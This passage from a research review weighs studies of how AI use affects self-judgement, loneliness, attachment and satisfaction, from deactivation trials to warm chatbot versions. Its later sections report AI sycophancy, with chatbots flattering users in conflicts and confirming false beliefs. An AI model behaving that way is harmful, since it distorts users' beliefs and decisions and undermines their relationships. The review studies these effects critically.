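| Students with AI access (Contractor and Reyes) | About right on AI's effect | AI while learning, none in the tests | A week later, after an unaided test |
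| Students without access (Contractor and Reyes) | Far too high on AI's effect | No AI | A week later, after the same test |
| Developers (Becker and colleagues) | Wrong about the direction of the effect | Some tasks with AI, some without | After all the tasks |
| Othello players (Li and colleagues) | Felt more successful, with no reliable advantage | One game with AI, two without | Right after the unaided games |
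| ChatGPT users (Fernandes and colleagues) | Too high on their own score | AI on every problem | Right after the problems |

The best evidence is about experience using AI, because Contractor and Reyes assigned it at random. Both groups of students took the same delayed test and answered the same kind of questions about it, but their estimates differed by more than 20 points. Using AI for the task probably made students more realistic, although the low scores they gave themselves may explain some of the difference. Using AI for other coursework evidently did not have this effect, since most of the students without access must have done that too.

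People can misjudge AI's effect even after working both with and without it. METR's developers did both, on the same projects and in random order, and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Perhaps trying both helps only when the tasks are easy to compare, as they might be in two rounds of similar puzzles but aren't in a week of unrelated bugs.

Feedback is another plausible explanation. The developers never saw their times added up, and the Othello players learned which of their moves had been good only after they had rated themselves. In HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Daniela Fernandes similarly complains that with current AI tools "we are not learning about our mistakes". By contrast, people in the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues saw the correct answer after every problem and did not become overconfident. But feedback can't explain every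 result, because the Middlebury students apparently got no marks before they made their estimates. They may have learned enough about how they were doing from taking a hard test on their own.

The timing of help may matter too. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments with 2,440 people on how well they judge their own ability after outside help. They judged it better when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose to ask for it. A delay gives a person a chance to find out that she doesn't know the answer before she sees it. This could explain why Fernandes's participants judged themselves so badly, as they had to consult ChatGPT on every problem and could do so immediately. The Middlebury students could choose whether to use AI, but so could METR's developers, who still misjudged its effect.

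The delay between using AI and judging its effect is of another kind and may work differently. A student who looks at her essay a minute after ChatGPT has helped her write it sees mainly how good the essay is. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that such work is no longer a reliable sign of a person's own competence, because a novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's. A week later, she no longer has the essay in front of her and has just found out how much she can remember. That would give more reason to trust the judgments of the Middlebury students than those of the Othello players, who rated themselves minutes after losing their coach. No one has yet tested this by asking the same people at both times.

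If these explanations are roughly right, a programmer's belief that she could still write the code herself deserves more trust when she has recently tried. Her belief that the assistant saves her time is less reliable than her long experience with it might suggest, unless she has recorded how long similar tasks took with and without it and compared the totals.

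## Does heavy chatbot use make people lonelier?

Someone who talks to a chatbot most evenings may approve of the habit because she believes it keeps her from feeling lonely. That belief is harder to check than a programmer's belief that AI saves her time, since the programmer can at least keep records. Loneliness is a gap between the connection a person has with others and the connection she wants, so researchers have to ask her about it. They also have to work out how lonely she would have been without the chatbot.

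Comparing heavy users with light users can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier, because lonely people may be the ones who turn to chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research on AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance. People with few social ties who sought emotional support from them had lower wellbeing. The companions may be to blame, as the headline suggests, or something else, such as a divorce, could have both made people unhappy and given them more free time to spend with chatbots. To separate these explanations, researchers have randomly assigned people to different chatbots, followed users for a year, and paid people to stop using them.

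### What OpenAI and MIT randomised

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. Participants got a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics (such as a treasured memory), practical topics (such as how to budget) or topics of their own choice. Participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

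The trial randomly assigned each participant a chatbot version and topics, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot. The assigned versions and topics had no significant effects on the outcomes. People who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier at the end and had less contact with others, and the heaviest users had become more emotionally dependent on it. The trial's warning about heavy use therefore comes from comparing people who chose different amounts of use, which has the same weakness as any observational study. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint statement with the MIT Media Lab, states that these links are correlational, not causal.

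The researchers took people's initial loneliness into account, which removes much of the problem but not all of it. A short questionnaire measures loneliness imprecisely, so some of the initial difference between heavy and light users would remain. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might also have become lonelier and used the chatbot more because of the breakup. Average use was only about five minutes a day, so it is hard to believe that the chatbot cut many people off from their friends.

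Voice users were less lonely than text users after the researchers adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, but that adjustment makes even this comparison less reliable. The engaging voice may have drawn people into longer conversations, since the most common condition among the heaviest users was the engaging voice with no set topic. If a text user and a voice user both chatted for fifteen minutes a day, the text user probably did so because she wanted to, while the voice user may have been drawn in by the voice. Treating them as alike undoes some of the balance that random assignment created.

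On average, participants were less lonely after the four weeks than before. That isn't good evidence of a benefit, because the study had no group without a chatbot for comparison. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked it.

Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations from ordinary ChatGPT users to find emotional content, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed any given type of emotional content rarely or never, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. In a separate survey with 4,076 responses, heavy voice users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not.

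A classifier can pick out conversations that sound lonely, but it can't show whether the person has become lonelier since she started using ChatGPT. The analysis is more useful for showing that "heavy" use can mean very different things. Someone who spends three hours a day on spreadsheets with ChatGPT and someone who spends three hours a day telling it about her marriage are both heavy users, and averaging across both kinds of user could hide a large effect on either.

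### Following people for a year

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied people whose use is more often social. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personas. About a year later, they surveyed 439 of them again. They measured thriving with a broad questionnaire that covers life satisfaction and positive feelings, among other things, rather than using a loneliness scale.

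People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start did not have detectably lower wellbeing a year later, after the researchers accounted for their initial wellbeing and later use. The estimated difference was 0.03 SD for each SD of initial use (*p* = .509). Using the chatbots for companionship and confiding in them had equally weak direct links to later wellbeing.

The paper's subtitle nonetheless says that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through lower human interaction. That conclusion comes from indirect paths, which researchers calculate by multiplying one link by another. At the second survey, people whose chatbot use was 1 SD more intensive spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person. Each SD of time with others went with about 0.14 SD more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the indirect path:

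−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

On this estimate, someone whose chatbot use is one SD more intensive than average would have 0.02 SD lower wellbeing because they see less of other people. The effect is statistically significant but tiny.

The order of events is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and wellbeing. Their calculation assumes that chatbot use reduces human contact and that less contact reduces wellbeing. The same numbers could arise if people who had lost touch with friends became unhappy and turned to Character.AI.

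Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, largely because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but they could only use what they knew about the people who did not return.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, had a better chance of establishing whether chatbot use or loneliness came first, because they asked the same questions several times. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that they surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, US, Canada and Australia up to four times over twelve months. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants had used chatbots socially, for example for regular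 conversation or advice on life decisions.

People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their social use also tended to feel more isolated in the following survey. Loneliness and chatbot use could therefore each increase the other.

However, Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but increased use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure captures a stable self-image, which a technology is unlikely to change in a few months. That is plausible, but the single-question result could also be a chance finding. Folk and Dunn call their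 analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

The researchers asked about major events such as breakups and house moves, which weakens one rival explanation. But they couldn't ask about everything that might make a person withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot more. Slowly worsening depression, for example, might do both. So far, there is better evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbot use makes people lonelier, because the first pattern appeared with both measures.

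### Giving up AI for two weeks

To avoid comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, researchers can run a deactivation experiment, in which randomly chosen users give up a technology for a set time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran one with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. They asked 306 participants to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to go without them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

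Most of these people did not use AI for company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. If AI affected their social lives, it was probably a side effect of getting help with shopping, writing and work.

Loneliness in the 14-day group fell by 0.10 SD relative to the one-day group (*p* = .028). That group also reported more frequent in-person interactions, by 0.18 SD, and slightly more social support. In daily surveys they reported interacting with more people, and this difference widened over the two weeks. They did not report working significantly more or less.

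Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Zhao and colleagues note that other studies of similar length, including a UK trial of AI that seeks a relationship with its user, also found little change in wellbeing.

Participants' written answers suggest how giving up a work tool might make people less lonely. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. These conversations are useful mainly for the recipe or the idea, but they also provide social contact. A user who endorses relying on AI because it saves her from bothering people may not have counted missing these conversations as a loss.

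The effect was small. The average person who gave up AI for two weeks was less lonely than about 54% of the other group. Judging by the estimate's *p*-value, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.2 SD.

Zhao and colleagues also did not find that people who reported spending more time with AI each day benefited more from giving it up (the estimated difference was 0.002 SD). People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Perhaps AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, and the benefit of giving it up depends on how many small questions they have stopped asking other people. But the experiment could easily have missed a real link with daily use, because people report their own technology use inaccurately. It also included only people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

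### How much to trust the result

Zhao and colleagues lost 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group before the final survey of the two weeks. The bonus for complying may explain the gap, because it was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. Uneven dropout can create a false difference between groups if the people who leave differ from those who stay. For example, if those who left were less lonely than those who stayed, by the same amount in both groups, the one-day group would have lost more of its less lonely members and would look lonelier than it should.

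To produce a gap of 0.10 SD in this way, the people who left would have to be nearly 0.9 SD less lonely than those who stayed:

0.10 / (0.257 − 0.141) ≈ 0.86

That seems too large to be likely. But a difference of about 0.4 SD would be enough if the dropouts were unusual only in the one-day group. This is easier to imagine, since people with busy social lives may have had little reason to keep answering surveys for a small bonus. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they gave more weight to participants who resembled those who had left, which is reassuring only about the characteristics they measured.

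Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. Someone who has given up ChatGPT for two weeks may expect to feel closer to people, and may remember the conversations that fit that expectation. The other group gave it up for a day, which reduces this problem a little because both groups gave something up. Mood and general wellbeing did not change, which suggests that participants were not just inclined to report good news. This is weaker evidence against a specific expectation, because people who have heard that screens replace friends would expect changes in the same outcomes that changed.

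Zhao and colleagues found that people who were socialising more after one week tended to be less lonely after two, which fits their explanation. But they randomised AI use, not socialising, and participants reported both their socialising and their loneliness themselves, so a shared bias could have linked the two.

The null results for mood and wellbeing also need some caution. The researchers had planned the sample to detect effects of about 0.3 SD, so they could have missed an improvement as small as the one they found for loneliness. Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group had stayed away from AI throughout, compared with 92% of the one-day group. Lapses would normally make the measured effect smaller than the effect of giving up AI completely.

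The payment limits what the experiment can show about people who most strongly endorse their reliance. To take part, users had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. A freelancer who earns much more than that with ChatGPT's help would probably refuse. So might someone who has nobody else to talk to, and two weeks without a chatbot could make that person lonelier. The result applies to people who could do without AI at a modest price. (An OpenAI grant helped to pay the participants, though the company had no role in the design or analysis.)

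### Comparing people's accounts with the measurements

The experiment also offered two chances to compare what participants said with other evidence. At the end of the two weeks, Zhao and colleagues asked those who had abstained how their social interactions had changed. People reported little or no change in 42.3% of the answers, an improvement in 41.5%, and a worse or mixed experience in 8.8%.

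The average increase of 0.18 SD in social contact doesn't show that the 42.3% failed to notice a benefit from giving up AI, because the average can rise without everyone changing. If the 41.5% who described an improvement had each gained half an SD, the 8.8% had each lost half an SD and everyone else had stayed the same, the average gain would be 0.16 SD, close to the measured figure, and everyone's report would be accurate.

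To find out, the researchers could check whether the people who described an improvement were the ones whose reported contact had increased, but the paper does not include this comparison. It also has no such answers from the one-day group, some of whom might have described an improvement too. And the researchers asked about participants' social lives, not whether they were glad to rely on AI.

The second comparison took place two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again. Those who had gone without it for 14 days reported spending 0.43 SD less time with AI than the one-day group, and using it less intensively. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time.

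People who had gone two weeks without AI may have thought of themselves as lighter users and answered accordingly. They may also have cut back on other AI services, which the ChatGPT records would not include. The records are also too imprecise to show that the participants were wrong. Judging by the reported *p*-value, the true difference in recorded time could be anything from a fall of about 1 SD to a rise of nearly 0.8 SD, a range that includes the fall people reported. The estimate for messages is more precise, and its range narrowly excludes a fall that large.

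The mismatch matters because the same follow-up survey contained the strongest result on loneliness. People who had abstained for 14 days were 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group, a bigger gap than during the two weeks. If they had kept their AI use down, or had kept asking friends for help, a lasting effect makes sense. If they had gone back to using ChatGPT as before but believed they hadn't, they may also have described their social lives too favorably. The records don't show which happened, but they are a reason to put more weight on the smaller result from the two weeks when the researchers were enforcing the ban.

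### Fifteen minutes with a companion

The best evidence that chatbots can relieve loneliness comes from much shorter experiments. In an April 2023 experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot that posed as a human, and the researchers analysed only those in that group who believed it. Participants rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

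| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they thought was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to a chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and the small improvement after watching YouTube could have been due to chance. The groups were small because about half of the original participants failed a confusing comprehension question, but the results held when the researchers included them. The human partner was also a stranger from the same online workplace, who probably eased loneliness less than a friend would have.

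In another experiment, with 1,381 people, a companion chatbot that responded with warmth and interest reduced loneliness by 8.7 points in 15 minutes. An assistant that gave help without emotional responses reduced it by 2.1 points, and a bot that could do only sums, unit conversions and grammar had no effect. All three ran on GPT-4, with different instructions. People felt far more "heard" by the companion, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this explains most of its advantage. The difference between the companion and the assistant helps to reconcile these experiments with the deactivation experiment, whose participants mostly used AI as an assistant.

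De Freitas and colleagues also asked people beforehand how a conversation with the chatbot would make them feel. On a 100-point measure that combined feeling lonelier and feeling less connected, participants predicted 43.6 and later reported 34.5. So they underestimated the relief, whereas METR's developers had overestimated the time AI would save them. But most people in such experiments are not regular users of companions, and they were predicting only the next 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year has a much better idea of how she feels afterwards, but that experience doesn't help her judge how the year would have gone without it.

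### Why minutes and months can differ

In a week-long experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had one group talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day while a control group only reported their loneliness. The conversations continued to reduce loneliness through the week, with users' average score falling from 36.6 before each conversation to 30.7 after it.

These averages also suggest that the relief didn't last long. After their conversations, the companion's users scored about 5.5 points lower than the control group, which puts the control group at roughly 36, almost exactly the users' own average before each conversation. By the next day, then, the users seem to have been about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. The gap between the groups also didn't grow over the week, as it might have if the benefit had built up. The comparison is rough, since more people dropped out of the companion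 group (23% against 14%).

The control group, who only answered questions, also became less lonely over the week. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. Since loneliness can fall without a chatbot, the fall that OpenAI and MIT saw in a trial where everyone had one is weak evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness.

Over longer periods, what the chatbot replaces starts to matter. In a 15-minute experiment, the alternative may be sitting alone, but over several months it might be phoning a sister or joining a running club. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot...?*, tested this kind of alternative with 296 students in their first semester of university. For two weeks, the students texted a supportive chatbot, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote short journal entries.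 Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness most, and texting the chatbot reduced it no more than journaling did.

That result suggests that students would lose something by texting a chatbot instead of each other, but not by texting it instead of keeping a diary. It doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone lonelier. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. She worries about people who let chatbots replace "better forms of social nourishment".

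A chatbot could relieve someone's loneliness every day and still leave them lonelier overall. Suppose a conversation lowers a woman's loneliness by 6 points for two hours each evening, but these evenings gradually replace a regular dinner with friends, which leaves her 2 points lonelier all the time. Averaged over 16 waking hours, the conversations lower her loneliness by 0.75 points, while the loss of the dinners raises it by 2. These numbers are invented, and with a smaller loss or longer relief she would be less lonely overall. In either case, she could accurately report feeling better after each conversation.

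Her improvement each evening is easy to notice and probably strongly influences whether she endorses the habit. The missing dinners are harder to connect with the chatbot, especially if her friends were drifting apart anyway. She may also feel close to the chatbot itself. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially. People with closer bonds to their AI were much more likely to feel cared for and connected, but the closeness of the bond was only weakly related to how lonely they were.

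## Do users approve of AI use that brings them no benefit?

A user can feel close to a chatbot without being better off, and she may approve of it for the closeness alone. Her approval might come from liking or from wanting, which psychologists who study addiction treat as distinct. Liking is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it out again. They usually occur together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he stopped enjoying years ago.

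Liking and wanting are easy to mistake for endorsement. Ratings given right after a conversation mostly measure how much the user liked it, and counts of return visits mostly measure how much she wants to use the chatbot. She could like and want it a lot and still think she should use it less. A programmer might also endorse having AI write her software tests without enjoying the process or looking forward to it.

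### Four weeks with a warm or a cold AI

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured liking, wanting and wellbeing in the same people. Between April and June 2025, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Everyone used the same model, Llama 3.1, in one of five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The researchers made these versions by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with warm, personal replies (a "steering vector") and adding or subtracting it in fixed amounts. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed interest in the user's life. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version and to conversations about either personal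 matters, such as health and relationships, or UK policy.

The table shows the average differences between groups, on 0–100 scales except in the last row.

| Measure | Warm versions minus cold versions | Personal topics minus politics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | −4.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
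| Emotional health, in SD | 0.00 | −0.06 |

Participants liked the warm versions more, but the warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. Emotional health combined questions on wellbeing, anxiety and depression, and the confidence interval makes a difference of more than 0.05 SD in either direction unlikely. Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, did not differ significantly either (0.04 SD). The warm versions did leave people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, although this advantage shrank over the month. The trial therefore found a brief benefit from warmth but no lasting one.

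Both groups talked to an AI, so this comparison can't show whether a month of conversations was better than none. Kirk and colleagues also compared these participants with 1,506 others who had a single session and answered the health questions again about a month later. People who had discussed politics for a month had slightly better emotional health than the single-session group (by 0.09 SD), while those who had discussed personal matters were about the same. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to a single session or a month of conversations, so the evidence that a month of personal conversations brought no benefit is weaker than the evidence that warmth brought none.

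How helpful participants found the AI was a better guide to their health than how much they liked it. They rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, and those who used the warm versions had no better health. They rated personal conversations less helpful than political ones, and those who had personal conversations had slightly worse emotional health. These are only two comparisons of averages, and some participants may have taken "helpful" to mean informative. Still, the pattern suggests that people can enjoy an AI's company without believing it does them much good.

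### Less appealing but harder to leave

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants came to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. A developer who tested both in a single conversation would greatly overestimate how much more people would enjoy the warm one a month later.

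The moderately warm version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model fell between their unmodified version and the moderately warm one.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking participants every Friday how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it grew over the month in every group, slightly faster with the warm ones. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the AI.

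The growth in sadness is weaker evidence of growing dependence than it looks. Most of it came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. On earlier Fridays they knew it would be back on Monday, so someone whose attachment hadn't changed could have been sadder on the last Friday. Sadness also isn't quite the same as wanting, since people are often sad when a good holiday ends. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment deepens. They are more worried here because the feeling of being understood was fading too.

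Participants' plans to seek AI companionship in future are closer to wanting. These plans were stronger with the warm versions, probably because of the warmth, since the researchers assigned the versions at random.

### What the 23% means

Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking for the AI and sadness at parting from it had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more but felt less sad, and 23.0% liked it less but felt sadder. The researchers say this last group showed signs of a dependency forming.

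That description is strong for what they measured, because the main classification used only the direction of each change. Someone whose liking fell and sadness rose by one point each would count the same as someone who no longer enjoyed the chatbot but had come to dread weekends without it.

Many people would also fall into this group by chance. Liking fell for 41.1% of participants and sadness rose for 68.2%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% would show both (0.411 × 0.682). The actual share was lower, at 23%, so liking and wanting tended to move together across the whole sample.

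The comparison between versions is more informative. Kirk and colleagues report it as a "number needed to harm", a figure from medicine for how many people must encounter a risk for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

The pattern of falling liking and rising sadness was about 4.3 percentage points more common with warm versions than with cold ones, which is also one extra case for every 23 people. It was about 9 points more common among people who had both a warm version and personal topics than among those who had a cold version and politics, or one extra case for every 11 people.

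The evidence for warmth alone is borderline, because a one-sided test gave *p* = .025, which would be about .05 in an ordinary two-sided test. The "harm" is also a pattern in people's ratings, which may or may not damage anyone's life.

### Saying goodbye

Because people may misreport their attachment, the researchers added a behavioural check. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. The pay was the same either way, so participants who said goodbye gave up some of their own time.

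Forty-four percent said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness at parting than the rest (65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9). Campbell and Fiske recommended looking for this sort of agreement between very different methods, and it makes the sadness ratings more believable.

The check's results for warmth were less clear. The moderately warm version got the most goodbyes, but the coldest also got a lot, and the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, but this is the same non-randomised comparison as before. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

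Even a heartfelt goodbye doesn't show that people endorse their AI use, because they can be attached to things they think are bad for them. The trial measured participants' enjoyment, attachment and health, but not whether they thought talking to an AI every day was good for them. Participants were paid, and at the end 93.2% agreed that they had enjoyed the study.

### Approval of conversations that could do harm

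The adjustment that made the AI warmer also made it more sycophantic in separate tests, so flattery may explain some of its appeal. Flattery was also common in the potentially disempowering Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues found users rating highly. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

- In reality distortion, the AI might confirm a user's suspicion that her colleagues are spying on her.
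- In value judgement distortion, she might ask the AI whether her partner is a bad person and adopt its verdict in place of her own.
- In action distortion, she might let the AI script a break-up and send its words unchanged.

Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common kind, appeared in only about 1 in 1,300 of the 1.5 million conversations sampled from one week in December 2025. But moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

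The approval figures come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Approval was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. This held across topics, so a tendency to rate relationship advice more generously than code can't fully explain it.

Approval followed a different pattern when a conversation contained signs that a distortion had actually happened, not just the potential for one. It was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their values or made a value judgement that wasn't really their own. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may not notice when their beliefs have become distorted. Most of the users in their main sample who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them, in some cases after those beliefs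 had led them to end relationships or lose money.

This contrast is partly a result of the method. Remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" were one sign of an adopted belief, and remarks such as "I regretted it instantly" were one sign of a distorted action. People are likely to make the first kind of remark when they are pleased and the second when they are not, so a difference in ratings was to be expected. But the high approval of false beliefs does show that a developer can't rely on users' ratings to catch them.

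Users also choose which conversations to rate. Someone who realises a week later that the advice was bad may never go back to say so. A rating covers the whole conversation and doesn't show how the same person would have rated a more careful answer.

An AI classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for harm on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard, because the approval figures counted only moderate or severe cases, so a one-level difference between mild and moderate could change whether a case was counted.

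### Flattery and the quality of advice

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because researchers decide in advance which participants the AI will flatter. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

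On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering AI felt more in the right (by 1.03 points) and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (by 0.49). Yet they rated its answers as better (by 0.46) and were more inclined to use it again for similar questions (by 0.61). They also trusted it more.

This is good evidence that people can prefer advice that makes them less willing to make up with someone. It doesn't show how much of that preference comes from liking flattery, because the other AI criticised people whatever they had done. Some participants may just have disliked being told they had behaved immorally. A neutral AI would have been a useful comparison, but it would be hard to design because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as agreement.

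We also don't know who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. To address this, participants in the other two experiments imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong. Flattery made participants feel more in the right there too, by about 2.1 and 1.6 points, although it is probably easier to change someone's mind about an imaginary quarrel than about their own.

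In one of the experiments with imaginary disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but flattery changed their judgements just as much.

### Do students prefer tutors that teach them less?

Teachers similarly worry that students will prefer an AI tutor that saves them the effort of learning. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, call this a "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion". They argue that smooth conversation and immediate answers please students but remove the struggle that learning requires. Students then mistake the ease of the conversation for understanding.

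Researchers analysed 500 conversations between university students and AI tools. In a computer science course where students could use an AI assistant freely, 92% of conversations were mainly attempts to get answers. With tools designed to guide students with questions and hints, the figure was 66.5%. But the courses differed in subject and level, and the researchers did not test what students had learned.

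To check satisfaction directly, they used 100 conversations from another dataset, in which students had rated ChatGPT's responses. Satisfaction had almost no correlation with whether students were exploring ideas or seeking answers (*r* = −0.02). This suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to how students are using a tutor. It does not suggest that students learn least from the tutors they like best, which would require a clearly negative correlation.

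Other research also finds that students judge feedback by different standards from teachers. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), which covers more than 20,000 essay drafts by learners of English, found no significant overlap between the AI comments that students liked and those that teachers rated highly. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) found that measures of students' engagement were better predictors of whether they would call feedback helpful than most of the feedback's pedagogical qualities were. The essay study did not measure learning, so it can't show whether the students or the teachers were better judges of what helps.

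Where researchers have measured learning, the results don't suggest that satisfaction generally rises as learning falls. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), students learned as much from AI feedback as from an educator's, but were more satisfied with the AI feedback and reported less mental effort. Their greater satisfaction was reasonable, since most people would be pleased to learn the same amount with less effort.

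Students may also like what helps them. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) asked students what they liked about the AI tools in their courses. Of the 1,414 who gave an informative answer, 49.2% mentioned extra practice and 14.5% mentioned saving time.

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave students an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than a control group that watched unrelated videos, and about as much as students with a human tutor. In the maths sessions, students who sent the AI more messages tended to get more practice problems right, and those who got more right tended to improve more. The researchers didn't randomise how much students engaged, so keener students may have both sent more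 messages and improved more. But a tutor that students enjoy using can evidently also teach them, especially if they enjoy the practice.

### Is a good rating an endorsement?

Someone who trusts users' judgement could reply that a person may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and still think, once she is calmer, that she shouldn't consult a chatbot about her quarrels.

There is some support for the idea that people want something different in the moment from what they favour in general. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) asked students what good help from an AI tutor would look like, and 54.9% wrote that it should never give the answer directly. Yet most of the conversations that Kobler and colleagues analysed were attempts to get answers. These were different students, so the comparison is consistent with the idea but doesn't show that anyone acted against their own principles. Experience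 can also change a first impression, as it did when participants in the UK trial tired of the warm AI.

These studies do not show that users endorse AI use that brings them no benefit. Users rated single conversations, a few weeks of chat or a tutor's feedback, not whether their reliance on AI as a whole was good for them.

But thinking about it longer wouldn't necessarily lead users to a sounder judgement. A woman whose chatbot has convinced her that her colleagues are spying on her would start from that belief, and might well conclude that only the chatbot had told her the truth. Accurate information would help only if she accepted it. In the UK trial, a month with a warm version of the AI also made participants more interested in AI companionship, which adds evidence that an AI can shift the standard by which people judge it.

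Ratings can also do harm even when they aren't endorsements, because developers use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make such replies much more or less common. So training on preferences may not make the problem much worse, but developers can't rely on it to remove the problem.

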